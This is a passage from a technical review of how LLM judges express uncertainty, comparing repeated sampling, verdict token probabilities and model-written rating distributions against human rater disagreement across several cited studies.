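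If Sunkavalli had used a temperature of 0.3 instead of 0.7, the same judges would very likely have appeared more certain about the same essays. But the average scores barely depended on temperature, changing by at most 9 points between the two settings.

The audit also shows that averaging repeated runs makes a judge's score more precise but does not necessarily make it correct. Averaging three runs cuts the typical run-to-run error from 43 points to 25. But the judges' average scores differed from one another by up to 219 points, and averaging more runs from one judge does not reduce that gap. Even after adjusting for some judges being harsher overall, different judges disagreed about particular essays more (a standard deviation of 59 points) than a single judge disagreed with itself. One judge's runs therefore understated even the disagreement among models. Two trained people had scored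 each essay in four sets of English essays. The best judge came closer to the human scores than the two people came to each other on only one of those sets.

A judge model that scores more consistently can agree less with human raters. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small models score 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100 and compared their scores with the average scores of nine people. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of the answers, and its scores had a correlation of 0.275 with the human averages. Qwen2.5-7B did so on 92.3% of the answers and had a correlation of 0.340. Its scores differed from the human averages by 19 points on average, compared with 28 for LLaMA-3-8B.

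This is a weak basis for ranking the two judges, because the confidence intervals of the correlations overlap widely and Tiwari does not state the judges' temperature. It does show that near-perfect repetition can occur alongside poor agreement. It can't show whether a judge's spread follows human disagreement, because the nine people hardly disagreed, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.967.

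A judge can also repeat the same verdict because of a fixed bias. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges at temperature 0 and found two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose verdicts were highly stable between runs but clearly favoured an answer because of its position in the prompt. A judge that always picked the first answer would show no spread, even on comparisons that divide human raters evenly.

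Haldar and Hockenmaier compared three judge models and found that the more repeatable ones were also more accurate. Each model judged three times whether summaries were consistent with their source articles. They measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement between runs (alpha) | Accuracy, single run | Accuracy, majority of three runs | Accuracy, sampling off |
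|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Accuracy here is the average of the rates for consistent and inconsistent summaries. The likely reason is that a more capable model is more often right and less often split almost evenly between verdicts. Tiwari's two judges differ less in ability, so other factors can determine their order. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching sampling off hurts accuracy, but the loss is 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, no more than the normal variation between single runs. The gain from taking a majority vote, 1.2 to 2.5 points, is more convincing. However, majority voting assumes that the variation between runs is error around one correct answer, rather than a reflection of human disagreement.

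The same experiment shows that overall agreement is a poor guide to whether a judge can stand in for a panel of people. On MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot conversations in which raters pick the better one or call a tie, agreement between people was 0.478. Agreement between runs of a single judge was 0.265 for Llama, 0.507 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.563 for Qwen3. Llama's verdicts thus varied more from run to run than the human verdicts varied from person to person. DeepSeek-R1 came close to the human level, but its overall agreement would be the same if its verdicts varied only on conversations about which people agreed.

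## Token probabilities of the verdict

When a judge answers in a single token, an analyst who can see the token probabilities needs only one call instead of many runs.

Suppose the prompt asks which of two chatbot answers is better, A or B. At the position of the verdict, the judge gives 0.62 to the token "A", 0.08 to a variant of "A" with a space in front, 0.20 to "B", and 0.10 to everything else in its vocabulary. (Services usually return logarithms, so the 0.62 arrives as −0.478.) The analyst adds the two forms of A to get 0.70, then divides by 0.90, the total for all tokens that express a verdict. The judge's share for A is 0.78, and its share for B is 0.22. Writing Vₖ for the set of tokens that express label k and P(v) for the probability of token v, the general formula is

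qₖ = Σ_{v∈Vₖ} P(v) / Σⱼ Σ_{v∈Vⱼ} P(v)

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, apply it to judges that give yes-or-no verdicts on whether a solution to a maths problem is correct. They rank solutions by the share because single verdicts would leave too many ties.

Dividing by the combined total for A and B hides how much probability went to other tokens. A judge that gives 0.07 to A, 0.02 to B and 0.91 to other tokens also gets a share of 0.78, although it was hardly answering the question. For this reason, *Prompting from the bench* (2025), which tests models on the ordinary meaning of words in legal interpretation, uses the difference between the two raw totals. The difference is 0.50 in the original example and 0.05 in the second. It flags the problem, but it isn't a share, so it can't be compared with a human soft label. Reporting the renormalized share together with the leftover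 probability avoids both problems.

### The limit of infinitely many runs

If the analyst ran this judge many times at temperature 1, with no improbable tokens cut off, 70% of the replies would be A, 20% would be B and 10% would be something else. Discarding the unusable replies would raise A's share to 78%. Repeated sampling therefore converges to the token readout, but estimating A's share with a standard error of 0.01 would take about 1,700 usable runs. A single call with token probabilities also shows a verdict with a 5% share, which ten runs miss more often than not. The same call gives the shares at other temperatures if the analyst rescales each token's probability before adding up the variants.

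The match is exact only if none of the replies in the other 10% contain a verdict. A reply that begins "The better answer is B" starts with a token that the formula leaves out, but anyone reading the reply would count it as a vote for B. If all of the 10% were replies like this, sampling would give A a share of 0.70.

Reading the verdict's token probabilities directly removes the sampling error but not the gap between the judge and the raters. If 60% of human raters prefer A, the judge's probability for A differs from that share by 18 percentage points every time.

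*Prompting from the bench* likens reading the token probability to polling a population and counting the answers. Lee, An and Thorne (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?*, instead liken sampling to asking many annotators for one label each, and the token readout to asking one person to score every option. Both methods give the same number for a one-token verdict at temperature 1, so settling whether that number describes one person or a population requires human labels rather than a choice of analogy.

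### Where the readout breaks

Commercial services often return probabilities for only the most likely tokens. Lee and colleagues had only the top five, and the total probability of the other tokens was unknown and varied from item to item. This matters less when the verdict has two options, because a token missing from the list can't be more probable than the last token on it. If the fifth token has a probability of 0.005 and "B" is absent, then "B" has a probability of at most 0.005.

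Fine scales lose much more probability to truncation. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, asked GPT-4o for scores from 1 to 99 through a service that returned probabilities for only the 20 likeliest tokens. When GPT-4o scored without written reasoning, the returned scores accounted for only 0.88 to 0.90 of the probability on average. Renormalizing assigns the missing probability to the returned scores, which will usually make the judge look more certain than it is.

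On fine scales, a model also favors round numbers. On the same 99-point scale, but with reasoning, GPT-4o gave an average probability of 0.036 to each multiple of five and 0.002 to each neighboring score. The resulting distribution has many peaks, but they reflect this preference for round numbers and are not evidence of distinct groups of raters.

Labels that span several tokens need more calls. The probability of "not toxic" is the probability of "not" times the probability of "toxic" after "not". The first token is often enough, unless two labels share it. On a scale from 1 to 10, a model that splits numbers into digits starts both 1 and 10 with "1", so the analyst has to make a second call with the "1" already in place to see how likely a "0" is to follow. Lee and colleagues avoided this by numbering the options and reading the number, but the result then depends on how the model treats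 numbered lists.

A reply with several scores raises a related problem, because each score depends on the ones before it. Wang and colleagues had a judge score two answers in one reply. Getting the full joint distribution would have required a separate call for every possible first score, so they took the most likely first score and used the second score's distribution given that score.

The analyst also has to find where the verdict appears in the output. Wang and colleagues first looked for the required format. If it was missing, they used the last position at which the permitted verdicts together had more than half the probability, and if no position qualified, they recorded the lowest score or a tie. This default is reasonable for measuring accuracy, but a study of disagreement would count a formatting failure as a unanimous verdict.

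Reasoning models don't begin with a verdict at all. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small judge models, models that always reason used up a limit of ten tokens before reaching a verdict. Many current reasoning models also come without access to token probabilities, which leaves the analyst with sampling or with asking the judge for a distribution. (The restriction is not new: Lee and colleagues could not get probabilities from GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023.)

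### Reasoning as a mixture

Call the text that a model writes before its verdict a chain. The probability that the judge ends up at A is an average over all the chains it could have written:

P(A | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) · P(A | x, z)

where x is the prompt and z is a chain. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) gives this average its own symbol, to keep it apart from the probability that the same model assigns to an answer when queried directly, without a chain. The two can differ, so switching the reasoning off is not a shortcut to the average.

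A readout after one chain gives only one of the terms P(A | x, z). Suppose half of a judge's chains argue for A and end with 0.99 on A, and the other half argue for B and end with 0.99 on B. Each readout has an entropy of 0.08 and a variance of about 0.01, so the judge appears nearly certain. But the mixture over chains is evenly split, with an entropy of 1 and a variance of 0.25. A single readout misses 96% of the variance because the chain has already stated which answer is better, and the verdict token only repeats it.

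The remedy is to sample many chains, read the share for A after each one, average the shares, and then compute the entropy of that average. Averaging the entropies of the single readouts would give 0.08 again. How much information the readouts add to a plain count of verdicts depends on how close the shares are to 0 or 1. In the table, half the chains lead to each of the two shares, so the average is always an even split.

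| Share for A after the two kinds of chain | Variance within a readout | Variance between chains | Chains needed, counting verdicts | Chains needed, averaging readouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 100 | about 96 |
| 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 100 | 36 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 100 | 1 |

The last two columns give the number of chains needed for a standard error of 0.05. For a judge whose reasoning nearly always commits it to a verdict, using the token probabilities barely reduces that number. Not having access to them therefore matters less with such models than it might seem, since the analyst has to sample many chains either way.

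A judge's verdict may not reflect everything the judge considered. Kamath and colleagues read 100 reasoning chains from their experiment on likelihood ratings and found that the models explicitly weighed alternative scenarios in 90 of them, even though their final ratings varied much less than people's. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, found something similar in fact-checking, where four judges could label a claim as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking evidence. On 150 claims with conflicting evidence, the judges chose "supported" or "refuted" between 21% and 48% of the time. When Xu asked again in a fresh conversation whether the evidence pointed both ways, two of the judges recognized the conflict on about two thirds of the claims they had mislabeled this way. Xu counted labels, not token probabilities, but the result suggests that a model can detect a conflict without its verdict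 showing it.

### The judgment distribution and human disagreement

Wang and colleagues tested whether a judge's token probabilities predict human preferences better than its top verdict does. They had GPT-4o and three smaller models judge pairs of chatbot answers from RewardBench and MT-Bench. The judges either scored each answer alone from 1 to 9, scored both in one reply, or named the better one. They did each task both with and without first writing a brief explanation. The mean of the distribution was more accurate than its most likely value in 92 of 120 comparisons. In the two scoring tasks, leaving out the explanation made the mean more accurate in 30 of 40 cases.

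They also correlated the standard deviation of each judge's distribution with that of the human verdicts, on the 961 MT-Bench items with more than one human verdict. The table shows these rank correlations and the judges' average spread on MT-Bench, with all scales rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Judge and task | Spread with reasoning | Spread without | Correlation with reasoning | Correlation without |
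|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answers scored alone | 0.041 | 0.116 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o, answers scored together | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o, naming the better answer | 0.012 | 0.114 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, answers scored alone | 0.068 | 0.093 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, answers scored together | 0.047 | 0.092 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, naming the better answer | 0.186 | 0.331 | 0.02 | −0.04 |

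Reasoning reduced the spread in every row, by a factor of nearly ten when GPT-4o named the better answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning collapses the judgment distribution. But they generated only one chain of reasoning per item, always taking the most likely next token, so they measured the spread of the verdict's token probabilities after a single chain. The distribution averaged over many chains may have stayed much wider, and they list aggregating many chains among the things they did not try.

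The correlations changed far less than the spread did, though they are computed from distributions over win, tie and loss, so the two halves of the table don't describe exactly the same output. GPT-4o's small spread after reasoning still ordered the items by human disagreement almost as well as its larger spread without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B had by far the largest spread when asked to name the better answer, but that spread had no relation to human disagreement.

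All the correlations are weak, but the measure of human disagreement is very noisy because each item has so few verdicts. MT-Bench has 3,355 human verdicts on 1,814 items, and the 961 items with more than one verdict average about 2.6 each. The correlation with the true level of disagreement is probably higher, though these data can't show by how much.

In HelpSteer2, raters scored single answers from 0 to 4 on five attributes. Wang and colleagues had the judges score 1,000 answers in the same way, without reasoning. The last two columns give GPT-4o's Wasserstein distance from the human ratings, again on a scale stretched to run from 0 to 1, using either its most probable score alone or its whole distribution.

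| Attribute | Correlation, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama 3.1 8B | Distance, top score | Distance, distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.218 | 0.188 |
| Correctness | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.219 | 0.194 |
| Coherence | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.149 | 0.134 |
| Complexity | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.211 | 0.199 |
| Verbosity | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.186 | 0.179 |

The correlations are weak for three attributes and absent for complexity and verbosity. The judge's average spread was similar for all five, which counts against Wang and colleagues' suspicion that it became more certain as it worked through the attributes in one reply. They did not test another possibility, that the positive correlations come partly from the limit that an average rating places on the variance. A judge that merely recognizes excellent answers would then get some correlation on correctness and coherence, whereas complexity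 has no such obvious top mark. Comparing only answers with similar average ratings would separate the two explanations.

As with the emotion labels, a closer fit to the raters is poor evidence that a judge's spread tracks their disagreement. Using the whole distribution brought GPT-4o closer to the raters on every attribute, including the two where its spread was unrelated to theirs. On MT-Bench, even this gain was mostly small or absent. On the preference labels that accompany HelpSteer2, the judges' variance did not correlate with human disagreement, and the order of the answers strongly affected the verdicts.

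### Token probabilities and frequencies over a task

A model can also produce a distribution within one reply by writing a long list of draws. In *D-Models and E-Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) compared the frequencies in such lists with the token probabilities behind them. Their prompt stated a target distribution and asked for a list of numbers that followed it. In one task, the target probabilities were 0.7 for the number 2 and 0.1 each for 1, 3 and 4. In a flatter task, they were 0.2 for 4 and 0.1 for each other digit from 1 to 9. Eight models wrote ten lists per task, and Gu and colleagues recorded the token probabilities each time a model was about to write a number.

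The table gives results for five of the models on the flatter task. Each figure is the average gap per digit between the target and the model's probabilities or frequencies.

| Model | Token probabilities at a single step | Token probabilities averaged over the list | Frequencies in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.193 | 0.026 | 0.028 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.182 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.151 | 0.023 | 0.025 |
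| GPT-4o | 0.106 | 0.031 | 0.013 |
| Mistral Small | 0.048 | 0.022 | 0.036 |

Llama and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly certain of each number they wrote, since a model that put all its probability on one digit at every step would score about 0.2 in the first column. Yet their lists came about as close to the target as those of Mistral Small, whose token probabilities resembled the target throughout. Gu and colleagues call models like Llama and DeepSeek-V3 deterministic models, or D-models, and models like Mistral Small exploratory models, or E-models. In one list, Llama wrote a block of 1s, then a block of 2s, and so on up to 9, skipping only the 6, so the list was varied even though the next number was nearly always predictable.

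A list is a single reply in which each draw depends on the numbers already written, just as a verdict given after a chain of reasoning depends on that reasoning. The mismatch therefore does not contradict the rule that independent runs of a one-token verdict converge to the readout. Gu and colleagues checked whether the deterministic models were favoring digits that had so far come up too rarely, and found almost no sign of it (correlations below 0.1). They suggest that these models plan the list in advance, but did not test this.

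They also conclude that models follow flat targets better than uneven ones, but this depends partly on their measure, which divides by the number of options (nine in the flat task and four in the uneven one). Without that division, the measure is the Manhattan distance. For the exploratory models' lists, this distance was 0.33 on the uneven task and 0.28 on the flat one, a small difference. For the deterministic models, a clear gap remains, with 0.45 on the uneven task and 0.22 on the flat one.

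The two types are harder to tell apart when the answer is a single token, as it is for most judges. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the average probability of the top answer was 0.895 for the deterministic models and 0.887 for the exploratory ones. Llama, a deterministic model, had the lowest value, 0.734. A model's behavior over a list is therefore a poor predictor of how concentrated its verdicts will be.

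One model can give very different distributions for the same item, depending on whether the analyst reads the verdict token's probabilities or has the model write out many answers. DeepSeek-V3 might list the labels of 100 imagined raters as 60 "toxic" and 40 "not toxic", yet put almost all its probability on "toxic" when asked for its own verdict. However, Gu and colleagues supplied the target split in the prompt, so they tested whether models can reproduce a known split, whereas a judge asked about human raters would first have to estimate it.

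## Verbalized distributions and stated confidence

An analyst can ask the judge for a verbalized distribution instead of sampling verdicts or reading token probabilities. The distribution is easy to confuse with a stated confidence because both are given as percentages.

Of 100 raters, 60 called the toxic reply toxic. A judge that answers "toxic" with 100% confidence is right about the majority, but its answer doesn't show that 40 raters disagreed. Confidences of 60% and 68% would be just as defensible, because a randomly chosen rater agrees with "toxic" 60% of the time and a panel of five returns a "toxic" majority 68% of the time. The question "How sure are you?" doesn't specify which of the three the judge should give.

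A judge can also attach a confidence to its forecast of how raters will split. If it predicts with 95% confidence that 60% of raters would label a post "toxic", the 60% describes disagreement among raters, while the 95% reflects the judge's uncertainty about its forecast. An analyst who used low confidence to find contested posts would miss this one, even though the judge correctly predicted the disagreement.

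A verbalized distribution is a forecast of human ratings, while the spread of sampled verdicts measures variation in the model's own output. The two usually come from different prompts and different tokens, and they need not match. If 60% of raters call a comment toxic, a judge could write "60%" in every run and also answer "toxic" in every run, so its forecast would be perfect but its verdicts would show no spread. Evidence that a judge's forecasts match the raters is therefore not evidence that its repeated verdicts do, or vice versa.

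### Stated confidence against known error

Checking a judge's stated confidence requires knowing how wrong the judge is, which is hard when the true split among people is unknown. Lail avoided this problem by using 500 three-sided dice of known bias. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, read a description of each die, predicted how 100 rolls would divide among the faces, and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The descriptions had four levels of detail, with 125 dice at each level, and the level was unrelated to the die's bias. The error is the Manhattan distance between the predicted and true probabilities.

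| Information in the description | Average error | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| Weak | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Directional | 0.34 or 0.41 (Lail gives both) | 59.1 |
| Nearly complete | 0.007 | 14.8 |

A forecast of one third per face has an error of 0.53 on a die that lands on one face 60% of the time and on each of the other two 20% of the time. With nearly complete information, the error almost vanished, so the judge could turn a good description into an accurate distribution. Its confidence did not follow the same pattern, and across individual dice, higher confidence went with slightly larger errors (a rank correlation of 0.22).

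Some of these values are reasonable. Dice are normally fair, so a confident forecast of one third per face makes sense when nothing hints at bias. The weak descriptions revealed only that a die was weighted, not which way, so a confidence near zero also makes sense. Even the 14.8 might be defensible if it refers to the chance that 100 rolls match the forecast exactly, because the most likely result for a fair three-sided die comes up less than 1% of the time. But under that interpretation, the 90.9 is far too high. No single interpretation of the question makes all four values reasonable, and an analyst who sees only the confidence can't tell which interpretation produced it.

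Lail also had the judge predict the raters' shares on 3,113 textual-inference items from ChaosNLI. The average Manhattan distance was 0.458, nearly three times the noise ceiling of 0.158, so the judge put about 23 of every 100 votes on the wrong label, compared with 8 when one half of the raters predicts the other. The judge's stated confidence averaged 90.3. Confidence was a little higher on items with smaller errors, but the rank correlation of −0.13 accounts for less than 2% of the variation in ranks.

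The entropy of the predicted distribution predicted the error no better, with a rank correlation of 0.11. This is less of a failure, because a flat forecast is correct for an item that divides people evenly. With the dice, however, this judge gave every face the same probability when it had no information, so a flat forecast can mean either that people would divide evenly or that the judge lacks information. Both experiments used one judge and one prompt design, and other models may state their confidence more sensibly.

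Stated confidence also tends to bunch at the top of the scale. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), a judge model and human annotators decided which of two stories was more similar to a reference story, and both rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The judge chose 5 for most items. Among those items, it agreed with the annotators 97% of the time when they also chose 5, but only about two thirds of the time when their confidence was low. The judge's top rating therefore covered both clear and doubtful comparisons. Its rare ratings of 2 or 3 were more informative, because on those items it agreed with the annotators no more often than chance.

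### Describing a split and answering from it

The gap between describing a distribution and producing one appears even when the target is known. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) uses five target distributions. Prompting for percentages, or for a list of examples in one reply, gave a total variation distance of 0.03 from the target. Prompting for one draw per call gave a distance of 0.52, so more than half of the probability would have to move to match the target. Seven changes to the prompt, including worked examples and an explicit warning about the bias, reduced the distance to 0.43 at best.

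*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which Llama 3.3 70B chose from a list of 300 American airports where a traveller from Indianapolis would fly. In 300 separate calls at temperature 0.2, the model named Chicago O'Hare every time. At temperature 1 it named O'Hare in 97% of calls and Chicago's other airport in the rest. When the prompt asked for probabilities instead, about 20 calls at each temperature covered 34 or 35 destinations, with an entropy of around 4 bits. The entropy of one model's answers to nearly the same question can therefore be 0 or around 4 bits, depending on what the prompt asks for. Huang and colleagues had no data on real travellers, so they can't show that the written probabilities are accurate.

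In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) used questions and human data from the World Values Survey, which covers attitudes in 66 countries and regions. One prompt asked a model to simulate a typical respondent's answer with a single letter. They call the token probabilities of the letters the behavior distribution, because the model returns the most likely letter when random sampling is off. Another prompt asked for the percentage of respondents who would choose each option, and they call these written percentages the knowledge distribution.

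| Model | Questions with the same top answer | Alignment, token probabilities | Alignment, percentages | Top-answer score, token probabilities | Top-answer score, percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.9% | 0.765 | 0.875 | 0.799 | 0.809 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.5% | 0.804 | 0.865 | 0.813 | 0.791 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 60.5% | 0.779 | 0.843 | 0.748 | 0.765 |

Alignment is 1 when the model's distribution matches the survey's exactly, and it falls as the Wasserstein distance between them grows. The top-answer score is 1 when the model's most likely answer is also the most common human answer, and it falls as the number of steps between the two answers grows.

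On average, the two prompts led to different top answers on 37% of the questions. For all three models, the stated percentages were closer to the survey than the token probabilities were, but their top answers were hardly better, so the advantage is in the shape of the distribution. On a scale where 1 is an even split, the average entropy was 0.77 for the survey, 0.83 to 0.87 for the stated percentages and 0.17 to 0.51 for the token probabilities.

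The prompt may account for some of that concentration. If 60% of a country agrees with a statement, "agree" is the right answer for a typical respondent every time, so a model that follows the instruction literally should put nearly all its probability on "agree". But this can't explain the 37%, because the model's top answer would then match the country's.

The percentages can also score well for the wrong reason. When the prompt named no country, Mongolia was the second-closest match to OLMo's percentages among 66 countries and regions, although the model's training data contained virtually no Mongolian text. Mongolian respondents had spread their answers almost evenly, so a flat forecast would fit them well regardless of what the model had learned about the country.

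Liu and colleagues propose a mixture of the two distributions:

D = w · D_token + (1 − w) · D_verbalized

They choose the weight w so that the mixture stays close to the percentages but keeps the top answer of the token probabilities. Across six models and three opinion datasets, the percentages had the same top answer as the token probabilities on 71.6% of questions, and the mixture did on 95.6%. The total variation distance from the human answers rose from 0.288 for the percentages to 0.338 for the mixture. A small weight can be enough to change the top answer. If a judge writes 45% for "toxic" but gives it a token probability of 95%, any weight above 0.1 raises its share above 50% and makes it the top answer.

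The mixture suits someone who needs one distribution to describe both a group's opinions and the answers the model will give. It makes estimates of rater disagreement worse, because it moves away from the human distribution to match a verdict the analyst doesn't need. Its average entropy is close to the human value (0.73 against 0.75), but blending a flat distribution with a concentrated one can produce that average without adding spread on the items where raters disagree.

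A similar gap exists in simulations of social behavior. In *Bias Cascade* (2026), every model scored higher when judging an effect on people than when simulating it. The best model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.847 on judging and 0.453 on simulating. Depending on the model, 21% to 35% of the simulated effects pointed in the wrong direction.

### Variation between written forecasts

A verbalized distribution is text that a model generates, so it can change from run to run. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, the competition entry mentioned in the first section, includes a reasoning chain that illustrates this. Qwen3-32B had to predict how raters would score a reply for sarcasm from 1 to 6. In the exchange, a man says he is quitting his job to travel with a woman he met the night before, and a friend bluntly replies that he is wrecking his life. The model considers 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 as the share of raters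 who would choose the lowest score, and ends with 0.7. Another run could easily have ended with 0.8 or 0.9.

The team had Qwen3-32B write ten forecasts for each item in four datasets and tested ways of turning them into one. The simplest is to average them. Best-of-N selection uses a second model to grade each step of the written reasoning as great, okay or bad, and keeps the forecast with the highest average grade. The team also computed an oracle, which picks the forecast closest to the human soft label and so can be used only when that label is already known.

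| Dataset (raters per item) | Constant forecast | Single run | Average of ten | Best-of-N selection | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, 1 to 6 (4 or 6) | 1.14 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 0.51 |
| Paraphrase, −5 to 5 (4) | 2.89 | 1.96 | 1.78 | 1.93 | 1.29 |
| Irony, yes or no (2 to 21) | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Textual inference (4) | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

Lower is better. The constant forecast gives every item the average distribution of the dataset, and on irony a single run was no better than that. The top two rows use Wasserstein distance and the bottom two Manhattan distance. (The competition's own scores for the bottom two, on other items, were nearly twice as high at 0.466 and 0.356, so the table probably uses the halved version.)

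Averaging improved the score on all four datasets, but this was bound to happen. For both distances, the average of N forecasts p¹ to pᴺ can't be further from the human soft label p than the forecasts are on average:

D(p̄, p) ≤ (1/N) Σₙ D(pⁿ, p)

Suppose the human share is 0.6 and two runs give 0.5 and 0.8. Their errors average 0.15, but the average of the two runs, 0.65, is off by only 0.05 because the errors partly cancel. If the runs give 0.7 and 0.9, both are too high, and their average is off by 0.2, the same as their mean error. Averaging the ten runs reduced the error by 8% to 9% on each dataset, so most of the error was common to the runs and more runs would not remove it.

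Averaging also flattens a forecast wherever the runs differ, so its advantage might come simply from hedging. To test this, the team blended single forecasts with a uniform distribution. This also raised the entropy but did not bring the forecasts closer to the raters' distributions. The gain from averaging therefore seems to depend on which items' forecasts it flattens.

Best-of-N selection was no better than a single run on sarcasm, irony and textual inference, and only slightly better on paraphrase. The same procedure raised accuracy on two sets of math problems by 14% and 18%. The team suspects that the reasoning about raters is too vague to grade, and gives examples of steps that would fit any item in the dataset. Even specific steps may not help much. An argument that most people would find the friend's reply sincere supports 0.7 and 0.9 equally well, so grading the argument doesn't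 help choose between them.

The oracle's scores suggest that some of the ten forecasts were much better than the rest, but they overstate what a selection method could achieve. Many items had only four raters, so the human soft label depends partly on who happened to be on the panel. Because the oracle chooses a forecast after seeing that label, it can pick one that matches the label by chance.

Asking for a distribution also creates a formatting problem. On the paraphrase dataset, which has 11 possible ratings, 14% of the replies were unusable, often because the probabilities did not add up to 1. On the yes-or-no irony questions, every reply was usable.

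How much a judge's forecasts vary between runs may indicate how far to trust them. In all four datasets, the forecasts that varied most also had the largest errors. This variation is a sign of the judge's lack of knowledge and should not be used to estimate rater disagreement. Small variation does not guarantee accuracy, however. When Lail tried three paraphrases of the dice prompt, the predicted probabilities for the dice with no information differed by only about 0.0002, but their average error was 0.53.

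Huang and colleagues studied stability on a larger scale, asking nine open-weight models for probabilities over the 300 airports and over similar lists of restaurants and products. Most of the detailed results come from Llama 3.3 70B, with 20 runs per prompt at temperature 0.2. The five most likely destinations were the same in 36 of the 74 pairs of runs they compared. The rest of the distribution, which held 37% to 40% of the probability, changed roughly twice as much between runs as the top five did. For a traveller from Indianapolis, one run produced 19 destinations, and 20 runs together produced 32. With the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the count rose from 29 to 100.

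This suggests that a few runs may be enough for a judge with two or three labels. With the 28 emotion categories of GoEmotions, a few runs would probably identify the most common labels but leave the shares of the rare ones uncertain.

Changing the model made a bigger difference than repeating the prompt. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between Llama models of different sizes averaged 0.36 to 0.50 (the maximum is 0.69), and two sizes agreed on the most likely destination for only 5% to 30% of traveller profiles. Changing the traveller's age in the prompt produced a divergence of 0.33, and changing their education produced one of 0.26. The square root of the divergence obeys the triangle inequality, so if two forecasts are 0.36 apart, at least one of them must diverge from the real distribution by 0.09 or more. A model can therefore reliably repeat a forecast that is peculiar to that model.

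### Training a model to write the split

Developers can also train a model to write better forecasts. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, did this with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, using a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. For each training item, the model writes a group of forecasts, and each forecast p̂ receives the reward

r = H̃(p) · [1 − d(p̂, p)]

where p is the human soft label, d is the Jensen-Shannon distance and H̃(p) is the entropy of the human soft label, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For the toxic reply, H̃ is 0.97. A forecast of 50% "toxic" has a distance of 0.09 and earns 0.88, while a forecast of 100% has a distance of 0.49 and earns 0.49. The training then makes the better forecasts in each group more likely.

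Wu and colleagues compared this with the untrained model, with training that rewards probability on the majority label, and with a version without the factor H̃. Accuracy in the table is how often the most likely label matches the raters' majority.

| Training | ChaosNLI, distance | ChaosNLI, accuracy | GoEmotions, distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 60.3% | 0.681 |
| Majority label | 0.477 | 69.9% | 0.542 |
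| Human soft labels, without H̃ | 0.192 | 73.6% | 0.449 |
| Human soft labels, with H̃ | 0.181 | 76.8% | 0.465 |

The reported 62.1% reduction in distance on ChaosNLI compares the full method with majority-label training, which raised accuracy but moved the forecasts further from the raters, as one would expect when the reward treats a 60/40 item as having one right answer. Compared with the untrained model, the full method reduced distance by 51.7%, which is still a large improvement. It also raised accuracy, so the model matched the raters more closely without getting worse at predicting the majority answer.

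Even with this gain, the model falls short of the human level. In the data that Nie and colleagues collected for ChaosNLI, two separate groups of 100 people differed by at most 0.07. The method is also not clearly better than older ones. On the ChaosNLI items with image captions, Wu and colleagues list 0.181 for an earlier method and 0.191 for their own.

They attribute part of the gain to the factor H̃, which should give contested items more influence. But GRPO adjusts each reward relative to its group:

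A = (r − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. All forecasts in a group concern the same item, so H̃ multiplies every reward in the group by the same number, and this number cancels out almost entirely. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give the same adjusted values as 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35. As the formulas stand, H̃ matters mainly for items with unanimous raters, where it sets every reward to zero and the model learns nothing. The difference between 0.192 and 0.181 may therefore have another cause, such as chance variation between training runs, and on GoEmotions the version without H̃ had the lower distance.

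Large errors can remain after training, even in an example that Wu and colleagues chose to illustrate the improvement. Raters gave 45% of their votes to "follows", 17% to "neither" and 38% to "contradicts". The untrained model put everything on "contradicts". The trained model gave 20%, 50% and 30%, which roughly halves the Manhattan distance from the raters' distribution (from 1.24 to 0.66) but makes "neither", the raters' least common answer, the most likely.

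Wu and colleagues switched off random sampling to keep the output easy to parse, so their scores don't show how much the trained model's forecasts would vary between runs. The training also rewards only the written percentages, so it gives no reason to expect that the model's labels would split the way the raters' do if it were asked for a single label many times.

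## The three routes compared on the same items

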